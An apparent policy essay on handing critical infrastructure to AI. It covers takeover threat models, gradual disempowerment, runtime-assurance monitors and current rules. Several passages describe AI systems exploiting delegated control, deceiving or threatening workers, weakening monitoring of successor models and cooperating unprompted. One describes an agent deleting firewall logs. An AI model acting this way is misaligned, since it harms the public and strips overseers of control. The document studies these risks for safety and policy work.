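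This objection is right about the most capable systems, since keeping a superintelligence out of the power grid would not be enough to make it safe. But delegation lowers the level of capability an AI system needs to cause a catastrophe. A system that has not been given control must break into many separate networks, learn how each works and avoid detection. One that already runs those networks has the passwords and knows how they work, and the operators expect it to send commands. There may be a period, perhaps a short one, in which AI systems could misuse control that people had given them but could not yet take it. How much people delegate during that period could decide whether a misaligned system succeeds.

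The most important delegation may take place inside AI companies. Anthropic considers its own use of its models more likely to cause a catastrophe than its customers' use, for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some situations. An AI system that writes code for its successors could pass on its goals or weaken the monitoring. Claude already leads 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this and several other items on the list as ordinary business. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

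For now, an AI takeover would be most vulnerable where it depends on people's physical work. Data centres need electricity, and more than 100,000 Americans install and repair power lines. If an AI system killed these workers or drove them away, storms and worn-out parts would eventually cut off its power. It would therefore have to keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and some of them might realise what was happening and resist. Robots that could repair lines and substations would remove this protection.

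### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano described how this could happen if machines become very good at improving whatever people can measure. A police force that wants less crime, for instance, may get fewer reported crimes instead. Society would get richer on paper, but the measurements would reflect what people wanted less and less, and the systems would become too complicated for people to correct.

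Christiano's essay also describes how the catastrophe could be sudden. Some AI systems might learn to seek influence because it helped them succeed in training, and behave well as long as that helped them gain influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then make several automated systems fail at once, making further failures more likely. People might be unable to recover because they had come to depend on the systems for defence.

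Andrew Critch worked out an economic version in 2021, which he called the production web.

1. A company develops software that can do a manager's job, and other companies buy it.
2. Companies that replace their managers with it decide faster and grow faster than the rest.
3. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, in everything from mining to computing, until together they no longer need human workers or customers.
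4. Their output rises quickly and their shareholders become rich, so governments hesitate to interfere, and the companies' dealings soon become too complicated to regulate.
5. The companies use up resources that humans need to live but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

No company in this story wants to harm anyone, and each may obey its owners. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made a related argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). A company that insists on human approval falls behind one that doesn't, so competition rewards the companies that hand over the most control to AI. As the economy becomes automated, people also lose the skills they would need to take back control.

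*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions might stop serving people they no longer need. Governments and companies look after people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they need workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes. A government that taxed AI companies instead would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Economic power could then buy political influence, which would change the laws that had protected people's share of the economy.

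How long this takes depends mostly on how large an advantage automation gives. Suppose automated companies start with 1 percent of a market and grow by a factor of 1 + a relative to the others each year. Then

years until they have half the market = ln 99 / ln(1 + a)

It takes 48 years with a 10 percent advantage, 11 years with a 50 percent advantage, and less than seven years if they double relative to the others every year. A government could hold several elections in 48 years and change course after each, but planning and building a large power line can take about seven years.

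In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that any handover of control to AI will be slow, because a capable model changes little until organisations have built products around it and learned to use them. Factories took decades to adapt to electricity, and safety-critical sectors are especially slow because regulators and managers demand evidence. They also argue that competition doesn't always reward recklessness. Uber and Cruise gave up their driverless car programmes after serious accidents, while Waymo, which was more careful, kept growing.

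The evidence from infrastructure mostly supports them so far. AI systems in power grids still mainly advise, and few financial firms have given agents broad autonomy. But their argument depends on accidents being visible and on someone having the authority to respond. A street crash meets both conditions. When a water company gradually loses the staff who could run its plant, or a government gradually stops depending on taxpayers, no single event prompts anyone to step in. AI companies are also free to delegate to their own models much faster than a regulated utility can.

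Gradual disempowerment becomes a catastrophe only if people are also unable to reverse it, and this is the least certain part of the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Citizens could also own shares in the automated companies, or vote to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these protections rely on institutions that AI is making less dependent on people. That is a reason to worry about waiting too long, but it doesn't show that a government would be powerless after ten or twenty years of gradual change.

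### One controller or many?

Whether one AI system or company in charge of everything would be more dangerous than many depends partly on what happens when one of them fails. Suppose there are five independent controllers, each with a 2 percent chance of a disastrous failure over some period. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6 percent

or nearly five times the risk with a single controller. If the others can contain a failure unless at least three fail together, the risk is only about 0.008 percent. So a large number of controllers helps if neighbours can limit the damage and does harm if each can ruin everything alone.

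Neighbouring power grids can usually help each other, but separate controllers can also fail to coordinate. In August 2003, an alarm system at an Ohio utility stopped working without the staff noticing. Two regional organisations were responsible for the reliability of neighbouring parts of the network, and investigators found that they lacked effective joint procedures for such an emergency. Lines failed for more than an hour before the blackout spread. A single controller with all the measurements might have predicted the blackout, but if its own alarms had stopped, nobody outside would have been monitoring the same lines.

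Dividing control among five companies may offer little more protection than giving it to one if all five use the same model, because a shared flaw can make them fail together. Separate AI systems might also cooperate without being instructed to, as Goldstein's simulated traders and OpenAI's test-taking agents did.

Competition also affects how risky each controller is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build a powerful AI system in which each team can move faster by neglecting safety. In their model, the danger could increase if there were more teams or if the teams knew more about each other's progress. A single developer would not have to race rivals, but it would have nobody to expose its mistakes, and its leaders would be far better placed to seize power.

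Spreading power around may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Bales describes a "polycrisis" in a world where no company or government dominates and no AI system tries to take over. He still finds it plausible that harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could combine into an existential catastrophe. Governments and companies with conflicting interests might be too slow to respond together.

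Many independent controllers look safer than one for running infrastructure, because an outage in one region is survivable and no single group can command the whole system. It is less clear whether having many developers of the most powerful AI models is safer, because one developer's mistake could affect everybody and each extra competitor may add to the pressure to hurry. Thousands of utilities now run the infrastructure, while a handful of companies develop the leading models. If those utilities came to rely on the same few models to operate their equipment, they would lose most of the protection that their number provides, even if they remained separately owned.

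## Which designs and rules limit the risk?

Long before AI, engineers had ways to limit the damage from machines they could not fully trust, and several of these methods work even if nobody understands how an AI controller makes its decisions. Each method has drawbacks, which is one reason utilities don't adopt them all. Few laws require them for AI. The most detailed official documents on AI in infrastructure are only advisory, and the European Union's binding requirements will not apply until December 2027.

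### A simple controller behind the clever one

A utility can let a trained controller run its equipment without proving that the controller is safe, provided a simpler one can always take over in time. Engineers call this run-time assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a plain backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

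1. The trained controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out the worst state the system could be in at the next check if the action goes ahead.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the backup takes over until the system is well inside its limits again.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are simple enough to check. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not match the trained controller's performance. Aircraft already use this design without AI. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one based on the older 747. In the automatic system that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground, the backup is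 a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The states from which the backup can always keep the system safe are called the recovery region, R. The trained controller may take action u in state x only if

f(x, u, w) is in R for every plausible w

where f predicts the next state and w stands for everything the controller can't choose, such as rainfall.

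### Working it out for a reservoir

Suppose a lake can hold 100 million cubic metres, its outlet can release at most 100 cubic metres a second, and the monitor checks every six hours. The backup does only one thing, which is to open the gate fully. The trained controller may release water at a rate u only if

V + (I − u) × h + E ≤ Vmax

V is the volume in the lake now, and Vmax is the most it can hold. I is the largest plausible inflow, h is the time until the next check, and E is the most the lake could still rise after that check with the gate fully open.

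Suppose the lake contains 82 million cubic metres of water, and forecasters can't rule out a storm that starts now and brings 300 cubic metres a second for 24 hours. The trained controller would keep the gate shut for six more hours to save water for the summer. The lake could gain 6.48 million cubic metres in those six hours and another 12.96 million in the next 18, even with the gate wide open. That would bring the total to 101.4 million, which is over the limit, so the monitor blocks this and the backup opens the gate at once. Even if the storm comes, the lake then peaks at 99.3 million. A cruder monitor that waited until the lake was 95 percent full would act too late, because the storm brings water three times as fast as the outlet can release it.

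The lake can safely hold more water when there is more warning of a storm, because the backup has time to lower the level first. The limits below assume that no more than 20 cubic metres a second flows in before the storm.

| Earliest the storm could start | Most the lake can safely hold now |
| --- | --- |
| Now | 82.7 million cubic metres |
| In one day | 89.6 million |
| In two days | 96.5 million |
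| In three days or more | 100 million (full) |

The guarantee depends on the figure assumed for the worst storm. If the operators allow for 400 cubic metres a second instead of 300, the limit in the first row falls to 74.1 million, and they give up 8.6 million cubic metres of water to guard against a storm that may never come. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this kind of loss by recalculating the safe region as conditions change and choosing among several backups. Their method kept a mobile robot with a trained controller safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

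Some good backup controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

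A monitor can prevent only the harms its condition covers. The monitor above prevents an overflow, but fully opening the gate could flood a town below the dam or leave too little drinking water for the summer. A falsified forecast could also make the monitor respond wrongly.

### When nobody can write down the limits

Run-time assurance is much harder to apply to a national economy. A government could set a ceiling on unemployment, but nobody knows a simple policy that would always bring unemployment back under it. Stock exchanges can at least pause trading after a large fall, though a pause doesn't correct a wrong price. Nobody could predict a steered hurricane's path well enough to define a recovery region. Switching the controller off would not be a safe backup either, because the storm would continue on its altered track.

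Even at a dam, nobody can list every dangerous combination of actions an AI agent could take. But a monitor can still check any command to move the gate, and engineers can limit what else the agent can do.

### Limiting what the AI can do

The water-engineering consultancy West Yost argues in *AI Guardrails #3* that people should be able to survive the worst recommendation an AI system could make about a water network, even if nobody intervenes. It wants safe pressure and clean water to depend on engineered controls that are "entirely indifferent to whether the AI is performing brilliantly".

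Physical limits on equipment can limit the harm from a bad command. In February 2021, a command at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator noticed and changed it back. Officials first blamed a hacker, but later accounts suggested that an employee may have made a mistake. In either case, a pump too small to deliver more than three times the normal dose would have limited any harm. But a pump that small also couldn't deliver a larger dose on the rare day when the water needed one.

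The safeguards for AI agents are mostly limits on their permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from allied countries, describes an agent that installs software updates and can change any file on a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which destroys the evidence. The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, preventing it from changing its own permissions, and having people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

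An agent with narrow permissions has to interrupt people more often. If it handles 500 requests a day, has to ask someone about 5 percent of them, and each answer takes ten minutes, answering takes more than four hours a day.

### Using more than one supplier

Grid operators can reduce the risk that an AI flaw disables all of them at once by using two models instead of one. Suppose ten operators share a model that has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a flaw that disables them all. If five of them switch to a second model with an equal but independent chance of such a flaw, the chance that all ten are disabled in the same year falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000. But the chance that at least five are disabled roughly doubles, to about 1 in 100. This is probably a good trade for power grids, because if only one model fails, the five operators using the other can still help.

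The benefit shrinks if both models learned from similar data or run in the same data centres. Cheating rates differed widely between models in Gray Swan's tests, so a bad second model could add more risk than it removes. Each supplier also needs its own contract, testing and staff training. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report, found that operators differ in resources, and a small waterworks may struggle to afford even one well-tested system. A regulator could instead have each utility in a region buy only one model, with neighbours buying different ones.

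### Practising without the AI

Regular practice is the obvious way to maintain manual skills. Suppose AI saves a waterworks $1 million a year, and the staff run the plant without it one day a month. Those 12 days would cost about $33,000 in lost savings. Keeping enough people to run the plant would cost far more, since five operators at $100,000 each would use up half the savings. A company that bought the software to reduce its staff would therefore lose much of what it hoped to gain.

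Practice on calm days is also weak evidence of how staff would perform in a storm. Some drills should therefore be unannounced and include faults, and timing them would show whether staff can act before the harm becomes irreversible. Each drill would carry a small risk but improve the waterworks' chances in a real emergency.

### Expanding authority in stages

A utility can delegate control in stages. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start AI agents on lower-risk work before expanding their autonomy and permissions. A waterworks could first let the software record what it would have done, then let it advise, then give it control of a few pumps. The earlier joint guidance also recommends taking authority back after failures.

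Evidence accumulates much faster for some steps than for others. To be 95 percent confident that the software makes a serious error in fewer than one decision in 1,000, the utility needs about 3,000 decisions in a row without a serious error. Software that makes a decision every five minutes reaches that number in about ten days. If the decisions that matter come once per big storm, with ten such storms a year, it takes 300 years. For storms, the utility would have to rely on simulations or leave people in charge. A major update to the model may make some of the earlier evidence out of date.

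### What governments advise

Nine agencies in seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Britain and Germany, wrote the most specific official advice on AI in control systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which they wrote with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, among them, covers the equipment that runs physical processes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They advise utilities to limit direct control by AI without a human in the loop, and to make sure every process can return to ordinary automation or manual operation.

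The agencies advise utilities to send data out from their control networks to the AI system instead of giving it permanent access. They say contracts should require suppliers to disclose which products contain AI and to let the utility turn it off. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. The agencies also admit that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for control systems.

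The May 2026 guidance on AI agents is stricter. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, though they also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Until methods for testing agents improve, the agencies recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Their advice that an agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain suits office work better than operating a reservoir, where there is no safe way to pause.

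Neither document is binding. The December guidance states that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". It could still influence later rules or court cases. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises organisations to expect more demands for compliance and to keep records of how they reduce risk.

### What the law requires

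The EU's binding AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such systems must manage risks, keep records, and design the systems so that people can override or stop them. Those who use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

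These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. The term "safety component" is also open to interpretation, and software that only forecasts demand may fall outside it, even if a grid operator can no longer manage without the forecast.

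American grid operators must follow rules that limit delegation, though nobody wrote them for AI. Mandatory reliability standards set the operators' minimum reserve and require people with valid certificates to staff the main control-room positions, so an operator can't lawfully leave the control room to software alone. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. But the standards can't guarantee that certified staff will question an AI system's recommendations.

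Rules for American water systems are weaker. A 2018 law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and prepare an emergency plan. It doesn't limit what they may delegate to AI. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction after several states and industry groups sued.

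A British rule shows that a binding limit can impose little burden. New home and workplace chargers for electric cars must wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before responding to a signal to start or stop charging. If faulty software told 300,000 cars to start at once, the delay would spread their 2.1 gigawatts of demand over ten minutes. Demand would then rise by about 3.5 megawatts a second, giving power stations time to respond. Owners can override the delay, and an attacker who changed the charger's software might remove it.

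On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit to find out how much AI the state's gas, water and electric companies use (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). An audit can reveal dependence on AI, but it doesn't require utilities to keep a fallback.

### Why Carnegie wants action now

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, argues that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. A handful of private companies receive most of the investment in AI. AI also needs the electricity, water and communications that it increasingly helps to manage.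 As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in.

Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments and businesses use methods that have already made other new technologies safer, and that they start before AI becomes deeply embedded. They think the current investment boom can bear the cost of extra resilience, but that changing course later could be prohibitively expensive.

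In control rooms, AI mostly advises operators, so the claim that it is becoming essential to managing the grid goes further than the evidence. AI's limited role also strengthens the case for acting early, because a utility that still employs experienced operators can keep a manual fallback for far less money than one that has to rebuild it.

The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the US government to designate AI infrastructure as a separate critical sector, partly because existing rules don't manage risks across the whole sector. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including stronger basic cybersecurity. The coalition represents companies that sell security products, so it has an interest in more spending on security. Colgan and colleagues found that current proposals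 for emergencies concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to stop it.

### The case against heavy rules

A safety rule can do harm by keeping an older, worse method in use. At Lake Mendocino, replacing rules that wasted water took eight years of trials at the dam, though the trials also produced useful evidence.

Delay can also lead to deaths. If a review holds back a system that would save 50 people a year for two years, 100 people die whom the system would have saved. The review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 100 deaths on average, for instance by removing a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill more than 10,000 people. A failure of a national power grid might kill that many, but few failures of a driverless taxi service could.

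Detailed rules may also fit badly. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* notes that private companies make up 80 percent of American infrastructure owners and operators, and that they use AI for anything from dashboards to teams of agents that support decisions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes about AI markets in general that rigid rules are unlikely to work when technology changes so fast, and would rather make companies bear the costs of unsafe AI. The EU ran into a version of this problem. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU delayed its rules partly to give companies the technical standards they needed before the duties began. The delay gives utilities 16 more months to install systems without meeting those duties.

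These objections are strongest against a rule that makes regulators approve every new version of a model, and weaker against requirements for the service itself. For example, a government could require a town to be able to supply safe water for a week without AI, and the rule would not need to change when the model did. Such requirements could vary by sector. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four kinds of oversight, matched to sectors by the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of a failure.

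Making companies pay for the accidents they cause works less well when the accidents are very large. A company worth $1 billion that causes a $5 billion blackout can go bankrupt and leave others to bear most of the loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the blackout. A requirement to keep a fallback makes the company pay for safety before anything goes wrong. Small utilities would probably need public money to meet that requirement.
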